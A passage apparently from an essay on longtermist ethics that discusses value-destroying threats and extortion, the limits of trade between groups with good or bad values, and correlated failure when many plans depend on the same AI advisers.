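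If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can also threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose good values are 90% satisfied, but 5% of all resources go towards carrying out threats, and each unit of those resources does 20 times as much harm as it could have done good. The harm then outweighs everything the good values achieve. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

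A trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the values of the people who make it. Ord thinks trade is unlikely to make the world worse according to the correct moral view, because people's moral views probably cluster near it. This argument is much less reassuring in Neyman's example, where nine in ten groups have bad values. Two trapped groups could trade resources so that each could build more of what it wanted, and everyone else might be worse off.

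The assumption that 10% of the designs will succeed may also be too optimistic. If each design has a 10% chance and they fail independently, the chance that none of the 100 works is about one in 38,000. But if all the designs rely on the same AI advisers, a single flaw in those advisers could lead every region into a trap. Trade couldn't preserve good values then, because nobody who held them would be left to bargain.
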